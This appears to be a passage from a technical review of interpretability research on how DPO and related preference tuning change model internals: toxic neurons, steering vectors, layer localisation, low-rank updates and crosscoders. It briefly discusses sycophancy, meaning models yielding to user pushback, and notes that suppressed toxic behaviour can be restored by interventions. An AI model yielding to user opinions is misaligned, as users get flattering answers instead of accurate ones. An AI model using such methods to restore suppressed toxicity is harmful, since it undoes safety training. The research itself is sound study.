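The same rule should apply to a user's stated opinion, but the evidence is less direct. In the most striking result, Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected labels, and their model almost stopped giving in to pushback. However, the pairs were neutral and didn't reward agreement with the user, so although the data determined the direction of the change, a person reading the pairs could hardly have predicted it. They also counted changed answers rather than measuring shifts in log-odds.

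In the image experiments, some MMHalBench questions test a related case by assuming something false about the picture. Bunny scored 0.83 out of 6 on these questions before preference training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Ordinary DPO therefore didn't make Bunny more willing to accept the user's premise, and mDPO, which trains the model to use the image, helped it reject the premise. However, the category has only about a dozen questions, and a false assumption about a photograph isn't quite the same as an opinion.

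Preference pairs aimed at one kind of reliance can also change another. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), DPO trained models to prefer a factual response over one that followed a misleading image. The models then followed misleading images less overall. But when they were given conflicting text and images, the effect depended on the order of the two. In one order, DPO slightly reduced the image's advantage over the text, and in the other, it increased an advantage the text already had.

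## How DPO reduces toxicity inside the model

Output tests can show that tuning changed how much a model relies on part of a prompt, but not which components changed. One of the most closely studied internal changes is how DPO reduces toxic language, such as insults and swearing. Lee and colleagues' study of GPT-2 medium attributed the reduction to a small set of neurons that became less active. A later study, co-authored by Lee, tested this explanation on four models and found that such neurons accounted for less than a quarter of the effect in each.

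### Which neurons promote toxic words

Lee and colleagues write the output of an MLP block as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = φ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the residual stream at one position, φ is a fixed nonlinear function and mᵢ is the neuron's activation. Its input weights kᵢ are called the key vector and its output vector vᵢ the value vector. (Attention heads have separate keys and values of their own.)

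If a neuron adds mᵢvᵢ to the final state, it multiplies a token's unnormalised probability by exp(mᵢ e · vᵢ), where e is the token's output vector. The prompt changes mᵢ but not e · vᵢ, so a researcher can list the words a neuron promotes without running the model. Training can therefore make a neuron promote insults less by changing vᵢ or lowering mᵢ.

To find such neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. Using the average of the final layer's residual stream, the probe classified held-out comments with 94% accuracy. Its weights form a vector that points towards toxicity, and the researchers picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to it. Several promoted swear words, and others promoted words such as "idiots" or "arrogant".

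GPT-2 then continued 1,199 prompts designed to elicit extremely toxic text, and an automated tool scored the toxicity of its continuations from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.453. Subtracting a single toxic neuron's value vector from the stream near the end of the network reduced the average to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's vector reduced it to 0.245. These directions therefore affect how toxic the text is. But the subtraction is the same whether or not the neuron was active, so it doesn't show how much of the toxicity came from that neuron.

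### Lower activity with nearly the same weights

For DPO, Lee and colleagues made 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's most probable one. The rejected continuation was produced by using the probe to push the model's activations towards toxicity during generation. Training converged after about 6,700 pairs and lowered the toxicity score to 0.208.

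Every parameter in the tuned model, including those of the attention heads, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means two vectors point the same way). The average difference in norm was below 0.00001, except in the unembedding, where it was below 0.001. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's pressure to stay close to the reference model kept the changes small. A learning rate of one millionth and only about 1,700 updates before convergence would have limited the changes anyway.

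The toxic value vectors were among the weights that DPO hardly changed, but their neurons activated less. At layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic neurons, the residual stream had shifted in a consistent direction, so it matched that neuron's key vector less well.

Lee and colleagues traced this shift to value vectors in earlier MLP blocks. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they could still contribute to it because GPT-2's inactive neurons have slightly negative activations instead of exactly zero. A neuron with an activation of −0.1 adds −0.1 times any change in its value vector to the residual stream, which moves the stream in the opposite direction to that change. Each contribution is tiny, but there are about 78,000 neurons in the earlier layers. If all their contributions pointed the same way, the total would be about 280 times as long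 as if they pointed in random directions.

The explanation only partly holds for Llama-2-7B, where DPO lowered toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138. The weights again barely changed and the toxic neurons became less active, but the earlier value vectors did not show the same pattern. Each Llama-2 neuron's activation is the product of two responses to the residual stream, and both responses fell. It is not yet known why they fell.

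Lee and colleagues at least partly restored the toxic behaviour in both tuned models, and they conclude that the capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed". Restoring the behaviour is good evidence that the capability survived training, but weaker evidence about what suppressed it, because a strong enough intervention can bring a behaviour back even if training suppressed it through a different mechanism from the one the intervention targets.

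### Testing the toxic neurons

If DPO works mainly by suppressing toxic neurons, then suppressing them in the original model should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this in GPT-2 medium. Setting the 100 most toxic neurons to zero lowered the toxicity score only from 0.453 to 0.403, and zeroing 1,000 left it at 0.436. Zeroing more neurons did less because many toxic neurons have slightly negative activations, which weakly reduce toxicity, and zeroing them removes that effect. Zeroing 2,000 toxic neurons with positive activations still left the score at 0.319, well above DPO's 0.208.

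Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, extended the test from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They trained all four base models with DPO on the 24,576 pairs, then used activation patching to set chosen neurons in each original model to their average activations in its DPO version. Patching the 256 most toxic neurons produced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

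These percentages depend on which neurons count as toxic. A stricter definition requires a toxic word among the ten tokens closest to the neuron's value vector. Under that definition, Llama has seven toxic neurons, and they account for 2% of the effect. A much looser definition includes every positively active neuron whose value vector points even slightly towards toxicity. The share then rises to about 41% in GPT-2 but is still only 3% in Llama. The original explanation is partly right for GPT-2 and mostly wrong for Llama.

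### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's contribution to the toxic direction fell during DPO:

Δᵢ = (mᵢ vᵢ before DPO − mᵢ vᵢ after DPO) · w/‖w‖

where w is the probe's vector. A positive Δᵢ means that the neuron adds less toxicity than before. This was true of 52% to 58% of neurons, depending on the model, and the others added more. The researchers divided the neurons with positive Δᵢ into four groups, according to the direction of the value vector and the sign of the activation before DPO:

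| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Typical change | Share of the four groups, GPT-2 | Share, Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Less positive | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | More negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | More positive | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Less negative | 50.9% | 25.5% |

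The original explanation covers only the first row. In the last row, a neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity slightly increases toxicity when its activation is −0.10. Raising the activation to −0.05 halves that increase.

Patching all four groups in the original models gave toxicity scores close to DPO's or lower. (A different scoring tool explains GPT-2's higher starting point here.)

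| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original, patching the 256 most toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Original, patching all four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Original, patching only neurons that add more toxicity after DPO | 0.853 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.611 |

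In Llama, patching the four groups reproduces about 85% of DPO's toxicity reduction. This is less impressive than it looks, because the groups contain only neurons whose activation shifts reduced toxicity. If training had shifted every activation at random, about half the shifts would still have reduced toxicity, and patching only those would probably make the model less toxic. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between a neuron's activation shift and how toxic its value vector was, and they describe the shifts as largely random.

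In GPT-2, the helpful neurons lowered the total along the toxic direction by 48.0, but the others cancelled most of this, leaving a net reduction of 7.2. Patching only the helpful neurons therefore produces a reduction nearly seven times as large as DPO's, which may be why it beats DPO. The 2024 version estimated that dampened toxic neurons account for 31.8% of the 48.0 reduction, not of the net 7.2. An intermediate version, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, put the figure at 4.9%. Patching the helpful and harmful neurons together would be a fairer test of whether MLP activations explain DPO's effect.

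The four groups also cover more than half of all MLP neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) points out that patching enough neurons can always restore the tuned behaviour, so what matters is how few are needed. In that study's tests of safety more broadly, patching about 20,000 neurons, chosen by how much they had changed, gave SFT models over 90% of the DPO models' safety performance. Patching random sets of the same size had no effect. The effect is much more concentrated than the one Yang and colleagues found, though the behaviour and starting point were different.

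### Editing activations without training

Yang and colleagues then tried to imitate DPO without using anything from the tuned model. They edited the 55% of neurons in each category whose value vectors were most similar to the probe. They lowered the activations of neurons pointing towards toxicity by 1%, making negative activations 1% more negative, and did the opposite for neurons pointing away from it. This matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama and gave lower toxicity scores than DPO in the other three models.

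The edit lowers text quality. One measure is the word overlap between a model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence and the real continuation. In Llama, the edit lowered this score from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO lowered it to 0.221. Editing 80% of the neurons cut Llama's toxicity to 0.045 but lowered the overlap score further, to 0.186. On perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, the 55% edit did better than DPO. A version that replaced the probe with the difference between five swear words and five friendly words also worked, but at the 80% setting it raised Llama's perplexity from about 7 to over 300.

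It is surprising that a 1% change does so much, and that a larger shift didn't work better. Changing 50% of the neurons by 5% lowered toxicity less in every model than changing 55% of them by 1%. One possible explanation is that the edit replaces each activation with a slightly adjusted average over many prompts. The paper's notation suggests this, because it uses the same symbol for such averages elsewhere. The edited neurons would then stop responding to the prompt, which might be what makes the text less toxic. Substituting the averages without the 1% shift would show how much of the reduction comes from the averaging alone.

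The patching experiments use averages, so they have a similar problem. But averaging can't fully explain their results, because patching the neurons that add toxicity made every model more toxic.

Matching DPO's effect doesn't show that DPO works the same way. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) reduced toxicity about as much as DPO by editing weights directly, with a quarter as many preference pairs.

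### More than a readout change

In both the original and revised explanations, DPO leaves the toxic value vectors in place and changes how active neurons are, so the model can still produce toxic text but does so less often. The main revision is that the change in activity extends far beyond the toxic neurons.

DPO changes more than the readout. Lee and colleagues found that the residual stream had already shifted by layer 12 of 24. Yang and colleagues' patched models kept their original unembedding, so new MLP activations can lower toxicity even when the readout stays the same. The reduction was generally largest in the later layers, though this may be partly because the probe came from the final layer.

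Evidence from other languages also counts against the simplest readout change, in which the model only lowers the scores of certain English words. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that DPO on English pairs reduced toxicity in 17 languages, including Arabic and Korean. In its models, the value vectors of toxic neurons promoted related words in several languages, so making one of these neurons less active can affect all of those languages.

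Most of this looks like gating, because the same neurons write nearly the same vectors at different strengths. The experiments don't rule out rewiring elsewhere, particularly in attention.

### Attention heads remain untested

Lee and colleagues report that DPO barely changed the parameters of the attention heads or the MLP blocks, yet activity in the MLP blocks shifted enough to change the model's behaviour. Attention weights depend on the residual stream, so they could also have shifted despite the small parameter changes. Lee and colleagues didn't compare these weights before and after DPO.

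It also measures the shift in the residual stream after the layer's attention heads, so the shift includes anything those heads or earlier ones contributed. Lee and colleagues compared the shift's direction with changes in MLP value vectors, but not with changes in the heads' outputs. In Llama-2, where the value vectors did not show the expected pattern, attention heads are an obvious candidate for the cause of the shift.

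One result does favour the MLP blocks. On 295 prompts that GPT-2 would have continued with a particular swear word, the steps that raised the word's probability most were all MLP blocks. However, this only shows which steps raised the probability directly. An attention head could still have brought in the information that activated the neurons in those blocks.

Yang and colleagues analysed only MLP neurons. Their patching copies a neuron's activation after DPO, whatever caused it to change. If DPO changed an attention head in layer 5 and this made a neuron in layer 10 less active, the patch would reproduce the neuron's lower activation, and they would attribute the change to the neuron. The results are therefore compatible with large changes in attention or none.

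Other work shows that attention heads can influence toxicity, although it doesn't test DPO. In *CausalDetox* (2026), switching off 36 selected heads in LLaMA-3-8B lowered toxicity by 16.4%, with little effect on perplexity. *Head Pursuit* (2025) reversed the sign of the outputs of 8 to 32 heads in Mistral, which noticeably reduced toxic responses, while doing the same to random heads left toxicity unchanged or increased it.

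GPT-2 may be a poor guide to where such effects occur in larger models. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) removed a toxic direction at different points in the network. Removing it from the input to attention worked best in GPT-2 but had almost no effect in an 8-billion-parameter model, where removing it from the output of the MLP blocks worked much better.

Neither study gave the tuned model its original attention weights on the same text to see whether toxicity returned. That experiment could show whether attention contributes to DPO's effect.

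### A narrow task with synthetic pairs

The training pairs make this an unusually simple case. No person ranked the responses, and the rejected ones came from pushing GPT-2 along the probe's direction, so it is not surprising that training against them moved activations the opposite way. Human preferences about helpfulness or tone might not match a single direction as closely. Even toxicity doesn't match one perfectly. When Yang and colleagues split it into three directions in GPT-2, for swearing, mild insults and sexual terms, about 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one and away from it on another.

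The larger models also appear to have trained on text that GPT-2 generated, since the preference pairs came from Lee and colleagues' study. This may be one reason Llama's perplexity rose from about 7 to 15 after DPO. Some of its activation shifts may also come more from imitating GPT-2 than from avoiding toxicity.

The model could also learn this preference from the response alone, because the prompts were ordinary Wikipedia sentences and the toxic continuation was always the worse one. The reward is therefore close to the s(y) discussed earlier, which leaves the prompt's effect on the log-odds unchanged at the optimum. Such training puts little pressure on attention heads to collect different information from the prompt. Even if a later study found that attention stayed the same in these models, attention might still change when the preferred answer depends on what the user has said, as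 it does in sycophancy.

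## How simple is the change: one direction, a few layers or a spread-out update

In the toxicity experiments, DPO changed the activity of many neurons, but in GPT-2 this shifted the residual stream in a fairly consistent direction. Some researchers think preference tuning is generally that simple and pushes the model's final state the same way on every prompt. Others place the change in a few layers, and still others find it in weights throughout the network.

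### One vector for every prompt

Raina and colleagues make the strongest claim of this kind, that DPO teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe". They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two sets of human preferences, one from OpenAssistant and one from Anthropic. They used the pretrained model as the reference, so the comparison isolates the effect of DPO but leaves out the usual SFT stage.

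For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final hidden state from the tuned model's. The average of these differences is their candidate for a universal vector, v\*. Most of the differences had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with v\*. They also stacked the differences into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main directions in a matrix and gives each one a size, its singular value. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first.

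Subtracting v\* from the tuned model's states brought its alignment scores nearly back to the original model's. In the reverse experiment, adding a vector to the original model's states improved its scores up to a point, after which the text drifted from the intended response. But the paper describes that second vector as the difference between two tokens' output vectors, not as the average shift.

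A truly fixed vector could add little new context-dependent behaviour. Like the tuning in case 2 near the start, it could make the model more likely to answer B, but it couldn't make the model give more weight to the user's opinion.

The measurements don't show that the shift is the same vector for every prompt, because cosine similarity ignores length. Raina and colleagues write the shift as α(x)v\*, where the number α can vary with the prompt x. Suppose α is 1 on the bare question and 2 when the prompt includes the user's opinion. Both shifts then point in the same direction, but fine-tuning has increased the opinion's influence. The subtraction experiment doesn't settle whether α varies, because its scores are averages over many prompts.

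Even when a shift has a cosine of 0.94 with v\*, its perpendicular component is about a third as long as the shift itself. Because the second singular value is so small, this remainder probably spreads over at least nine other directions. It could be noise, or it could contain the part of the change that depends on the prompt.

### Static and context-dependent steering

If one vector were enough, adding it to an untuned model should satisfy the training objective about as well as tuning does. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Anatomy of Alignment* with Gemma-2-2B-it, a released instruct model, and UltraFeedback, a large collection of preference pairs. They trained with SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses.

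They compared full tuning with two ways of steering a frozen model at layer 12, about halfway up. Static steering takes the average difference between the model's activations on preferred and rejected responses and adds that same vector at every token. Context-dependent steering uses a small trained adapter to compute a new correction at each token from the residual stream at that layer. The adapter builds the correction from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of about 65,000.

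| Gemma-2-2B-it | Preference loss on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 6.99 |
| Best static vector | 5.39 |
| Context-dependent steering | 2.58 |
| Full tuning | 2.19 |

The static vector achieved a third of full tuning's reduction, and the adapter 92%.

Even a third is probably an overestimate. With the settings listed in the paper, a model that gave both responses in every pair the same average log-probability would have a loss of about 5.01, so the static vector did worse than a model with no preference. The vector's strength also hardly mattered: one version had a loss of 5.69 at a tenth of full strength and 5.66 at full strength. Either applying the vector very weakly gives nearly all the benefit, or the figure of 6.99 comes from a slightly different evaluation.

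However, Ferrao and colleagues computed the static vectors as averages rather than training them to lower the loss, so a trained vector might do better. They also used a different objective, model and layer from Raina and colleagues. Their result is good evidence against a fixed vector as a general account of preference tuning, but they didn't directly test the DPO model that Raina and colleagues measured.

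A change can occupy few dimensions and still depend on context. *PALC* describes a method that uses a frozen model's hidden states to compute a different correction at each position, and its experiments suggest that capturing human preferences takes surprisingly few dimensions.

The adapter has no attention heads, so it can only use information about the prompt that the frozen lower layers have already brought to that position. Most of the reduction in loss is therefore possible with information that the instruct model already collects in its first half, which fits gating better than rewiring. The heads above layer 12 may still collect different information once the correction reaches them.

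### What the steering changes

"Context" here includes the reply so far, and much of what the adapter learned seems to concern formatting. Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the autoencoder's features by their text descriptions. The "alignment" category covered ideas such as honesty, ethics and refusal, and the "style" category covered punctuation, lists, headings and other formatting. The adapter cut the alignment features' share of active features by 44% and raised the style features' share by 155%.

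Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's changes to one category of features at a time. The loss rose from 2.58 to 2.63 without the alignment changes and to 5.12 without the style changes. The difference was smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 2.67 and 3.21, respectively. Some features were misclassified, especially alignment features, but the researchers found that these errors would probably not reverse the result.

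This may explain part of the static vector's failure. A vector added at every token can make lists more likely in general, but it can't make one start after a colon and end three items later. Much of the gap between 5.39 and 2.58 could therefore come from better timing of dashes and paragraph breaks, so it is weak evidence that preference training changes how a model uses the user's words.

The adapter also reproduces a tuned model poorly. It produced passages without spaces between words, and the 2B model's win rate on AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of replies, fell from 8.5% to 1.0%. The feature results show how steering one layer can lower this loss. Full tuning may rely more or less on style.

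### Middle layers or final blocks

Two studies reached different conclusions about where in the network the change occurs. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) used activation patching on the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. For 80 of Anthropic's preference pairs, Chaudhury replaced the base model's hidden states at one layer with the instruct model's, then measured how much more the base model favoured the preferred response. The effect was largest in the middle layers.

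The study doesn't establish that this comes from preference training, because its figures label the tuned model "DPO" while its text describes supervised fine-tuning. The patching results are also hard to interpret. If a patch replaces the residual stream at every position, patching the last layer should make the base model behave almost exactly like the tuned one. A small effect there would mean that the two models barely differ in how strongly they favour the preferred responses, so there would be little difference to attribute to the middle layers.

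The supporting evidence also has problems. A regression on the distance between the two models' activations singled out layer 8, but the coefficient was negative, so a larger difference at that layer went with a smaller gain. In another test, four directions of the tuned activations reproduced the full effect at one layer (161.6 against 160.3), but both values are very large changes in log-odds. The measure sums log-probabilities over whole responses, so a patch that only damages the model's predictions could also produce large values whenever the two responses differ in length.

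In *SPINAL*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2026) place the change in the final blocks, typically layers 21 to 30. They examined DPO-tuned models from five families. For each layer, they measured how quickly the singular values of the activations fall off and how far the next-token distribution moves between that layer and the next. They obtained each layer's distribution by applying the unembedding to its hidden state, as if it were the last layer. After DPO, the singular values fell off faster in the late layers, and the distribution moved less from layer to layer.

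The paper's summary score covers only the last ten layers, so it can't show that those layers changed more than the rest. The paper also defines the first quantity in two ways, one the inverse of the other, so it is unclear whether a rise means a steeper or a flatter fall-off. Randomising the final layers of Phi-2 destroyed the pattern, but doing so would badly damage any model, tuned or not. The most useful figure may be the share of DPO's squared gradient in the last ten layers. It ranged from 56% to 64%, compared with about a third if the gradient were spread evenly across 30 layers, which leaves 36% to 44% in the earlier layers.

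These results needn't conflict. The patching study measures the depth at which the tuned model's states have the most effect when the base model's remaining layers process them. Das and colleagues measure the depth at which the states and the predictions they imply look different. The residual stream carries any change at layer 8 into every later layer, where other components can amplify it, so a change can start in the middle layers and be most visible near the final ones.

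Concentration in late layers may also have little to do with preferences. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a final-layer concentration of about 98% to 100% for fine-tuning in GPT-2 and OPT, which run their attention and MLP blocks one after the other. The figure was about 47% in Pythia and 56% in CodeGen, which run them in parallel. A proper test would compare SFT and DPO in the same architecture.

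*Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) applies DPO to only the first, middle or last third of the layers. Like the attention-only training described earlier, this can show where preference training is able to work, but not where it acts when every layer is trainable.

### The dominant part of an update and the rest

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined the weight changes directly in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*. They used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains an addition of limited rank (number of independent directions) to each chosen matrix. They applied it to the attention and MLP matrices, with a rank of at most 64.

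SVD writes each addition as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each piece detects one input direction vᵢ and writes one output direction uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. Zhang and colleagues call the 16 largest pieces the "head" (unrelated to attention heads) and the other 48 the "tail".

A comparison of early and final updates covered 12 settings, including Qwen and Llama models, synthetic and benchmark-based preferences, and two training methods, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm). In every setting, a few pieces of the update grew much larger than the others, but the smaller pieces still made up a substantial part of it. In a small Qwen model, the largest singular value, which measures the size of the largest piece, rose from 0.0014 to 0.0170. But the effective rank, which estimates how many pieces matter given their relative sizes, fell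 only from 43.6 to 42.0. An update dominated by one or two directions would have a far lower effective rank.

To find out what the parts do, Zhang and colleagues trained two DPO versions of one model on tasks with checkable answers. The "direct" run favoured tasks that need little computation, and the "deliberate" run favoured tasks with several steps. They then loaded the head or the tail of each update into the original model by itself. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over two wordings of each task:

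| | Tasks like those in training | Unfamiliar tasks | Tasks designed to expose shortcuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 14.5 | 6.2 | 29.2 |
| Direct run, full update | 22.8 | 5.3 | 50.0 |
| Direct run, head only | 0.9 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Direct run, tail only | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.9 |
| Deliberate run, full update | 23.0 | 2.1 | 49.9 |
| Deliberate run, head only | 4.3 | 16.0 | 45.0 |
| Deliberate run, tail only | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.2 |

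The tail alone has almost no effect, while the head alone changes behaviour a great deal, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head carries the dominant effect of training. But the head alone often changes behaviour differently from the full update. In the direct run, it nearly wiped out the model's ability to do the tasks it had trained on. Across all six test scores, the head-only model differed from the fully tuned model by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 10 for the original model. In the deliberate run, too, the original model was slightly closer to the fully tuned model than the head-only model was.

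When Zhang and colleagues combined the head of one run with the tail of the other, the result behaved almost exactly like the head alone, with an average difference of about 3 points in both combinations. Adding a run's own tail to its head made a much bigger difference, 20 points in the direct run and 12 in the deliberate one. The tail therefore matters, but it seems to work only with the head that developed alongside it.

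Training with the head alone also fell short. Zhang and colleagues kept only the 16 largest pieces after every training step. In the direct run, accuracy on familiar tasks reached 16%, compared with 14% for the original model and 28% for unrestricted training, while accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 7% to 1%. The researchers suggest that the tail, made up of the smaller pieces, contains more conditional behaviour, which only some of the training examples reinforce.

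A more mundane possibility is that a useful direction starts small and is deleted at the next step, before it can grow into the top 16. Ordinary rank-16 LoRA training would distinguish the two explanations, because it limits the number of directions without repeatedly deleting the weakest. The tasks were far from typical human preferences, so the balance between head and tail may differ in a chat model.

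### Most stored weights stay the same

LoRA limits the rank of an update in advance, but Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, studied released models whose developers had trained every weight. They count DPO as a form of reinforcement learning. Between the SFT and DPO versions of Tülu 3, 81% of the weights stayed the same at 8 billion parameters and 95% at 70 billion. Across all the algorithms and released models they compared, reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

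Nearly every layer and matrix had a similar share of changed weights, including the query and key matrices that determine attention weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated DPO training but updated only the weights that had changed, the resulting model was almost identical to the one trained without freezing any weights and scored slightly higher on average (41.9 against 40.3).

This sparsity depends mainly on whether the training text resembles what the model would already write, and is not inherent to DPO. When DPO used unfamiliar text without first running SFT on similar data, only about 7% of the weights stayed the same. Removing the KL penalty from a reinforcement learning run made almost no difference to the sparsity.

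Whether a weight counts as "unchanged" also depends on how precisely it is stored. These models use a 16-bit format in which a weight near 0.01 can only move in steps of about 0.00006, so rounding can erase a smaller change. The steps are finer for weights closer to zero, so small changes to those weights are more likely to be kept. This might partly explain why two runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60% compared with the 37% expected by chance.

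Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had nearly full rank, 99.8% of the maximum for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. A few directions could still account for most of an update's size, because rank counts every direction with a non-zero singular value, however small. Scattered changes to a fifth of a matrix's entries will almost always produce full rank. Full rank in the weight updates also doesn't rule out a simple shift in activations, since many small changes can add up along one direction.

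### How a small update can change attention

An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so a single piece of a low-rank update can have a very specific effect on it. Suppose tuning adds δauᵀ to a head's query matrix, where a and u are vectors of length 1. The score that position i gives to token j then changes by

δ (u · xᵢ)(a · kⱼ) / √d

This is large only if the stream at position i contains the direction u and the key of token j contains the direction a. If u marks the position where the model is about to answer and a marks a user's opinion, the head will attend more to the opinion only at that position.

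In an invented but plausible example, a query matrix has 128 by 4,096 entries, each around 0.02 in size, δ is 0.35, and u · xᵢ and a · kⱼ are both 8. The score then rises by about 2, which raises a token's attention weight from 0.10 to 0.45 if the other scores stay the same. Yet the cosine similarity between the old and new matrices is about 0.9997. The similarities above 0.99 in the toxicity experiments are therefore compatible with large changes in attention.

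Sparse updates can have the same kind of effect. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each number in a query is a sum over 4,096 weights. If 19% of them change, as in Tülu 3, nearly 800 weights change, and their small contributions add up if they line up with a direction in the residual stream.

A fixed vector can change attention if it is added to the residual stream before the last attention layer. Suppose the same vector v is added at every position. Leaving aside normalisation and position encoding, the score for token j changes by (W_Q v) · kⱼ / √d, where W_Q is the query matrix, plus terms that are equal for all tokens and cancel in the softmax. Tokens whose keys align with W_Q v gain weight at the expense of the others. Raina and colleagues measured their universal vector only after the last layer, where it can no longer affect any attention heads. A constant shift in the middle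 of the network would be just as simple to describe, but it could change what every later head attends to.

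## Probes and learned features: what the model represents before and after

Researchers compare activations because the size and shape of a weight update indicate little about what a model represents afterwards. They run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and look for properties, such as whether a request is harmful, that are easier to read from one model's residual stream than from the other's.

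### Probes, autoencoders and crosscoders

The simplest tool is a probe, like the one that located toxic neurons in GPT-2. Training separate probes on the model before and after tuning shows whether a simple classifier can detect a given property in both versions. Applying the original model's probe to the tuned model also tests whether the property still lies along the same direction. If tuning only rotates that direction, the separate probes will do equally well, but the original probe will fail on the tuned model.

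A probe can only detect what the researcher has thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary of directions, called features or latents, without labels. But if separate autoencoders are trained on the original and tuned models, the entries in their dictionaries may not match. Using the original model's autoencoder on both avoids this mismatch but may miss anything new in the tuned model.

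A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. For a text x, it computes a single activation fⱼ(x) for each latent j, then rebuilds each model's activation h with a separate set of vectors:

h_before(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,before and h_after(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,after

plus a constant for each model. If dⱼ,before has almost no length, only the tuned model seems to need that latent. The usual score compares the two lengths:

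Δⱼ = ½ · (1 + (‖dⱼ,after‖ − ‖dⱼ,before‖) / max(‖dⱼ,after‖, ‖dⱼ,before‖))

A score of 0 means the latent belongs only to the earlier model, 1 means it belongs only to the tuned model, and 0.5 means the vectors are equally long.

A score of 1 doesn't prove that the concept is new. Suppose both models have a direction for apologising, and tuning makes the model activate it when someone asks for help with a burglary. On those requests, only the tuned model's activations contain the direction, so the crosscoder may create a latent exclusive to the tuned model. The latent looks like a new feature, but tuning has only changed when the model uses an existing one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, acknowledge that crosscoders can't distinguish this case from a new concept.

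Autoencoders and crosscoders, like probes, cannot show by themselves that a model uses a feature, because a latent can help reconstruct an activation without affecting the next word the model predicts.

### Six preference methods on three models

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six preference methods on three small models. The methods were PPO, DPO, SimPO, GRPO, KTO (which learns from single responses labelled good or bad) and ORPO (which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning). The researchers' "base" models are released instruct models, so any differences come from the added preference training.

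They had each model read preferred and rejected responses, and took the residual stream at the last token of each. They then subtracted one vector from the other and trained a probe to recognise which had been subtracted from which. These are the accuracies at the best layer, in per cent:

| | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 76.6 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
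| KTO | 92.2 | 95.8 | 97.0 |
| GRPO | 81.8 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| SimPO | 76.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| DPO | 76.7 | 80.3 | 84.7 |
| ORPO | 76.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read in all three models. DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in Llama and Qwen, while PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing.

The data may explain part of KTO's lead. Sinha and colleagues took each method's probe examples from the version of the dataset that suited it, and only KTO used the version with single labelled responses. KTO's pairs may have been easier to separate, or may even have combined answers to different prompts. This can't explain the differences between DPO and SimPO or between GRPO and PPO, since the two methods in each comparison used the same version.

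The stable results for PPO and SimPO could mean that training was too weak to change the models much. SimPO used a learning rate of 0.0000005, which is very low for LoRA. In Llama, the probe's best layer and the size of its weights also stayed almost the same, as they would if the model had barely changed. But DPO used the same learning rate, and its results changed.

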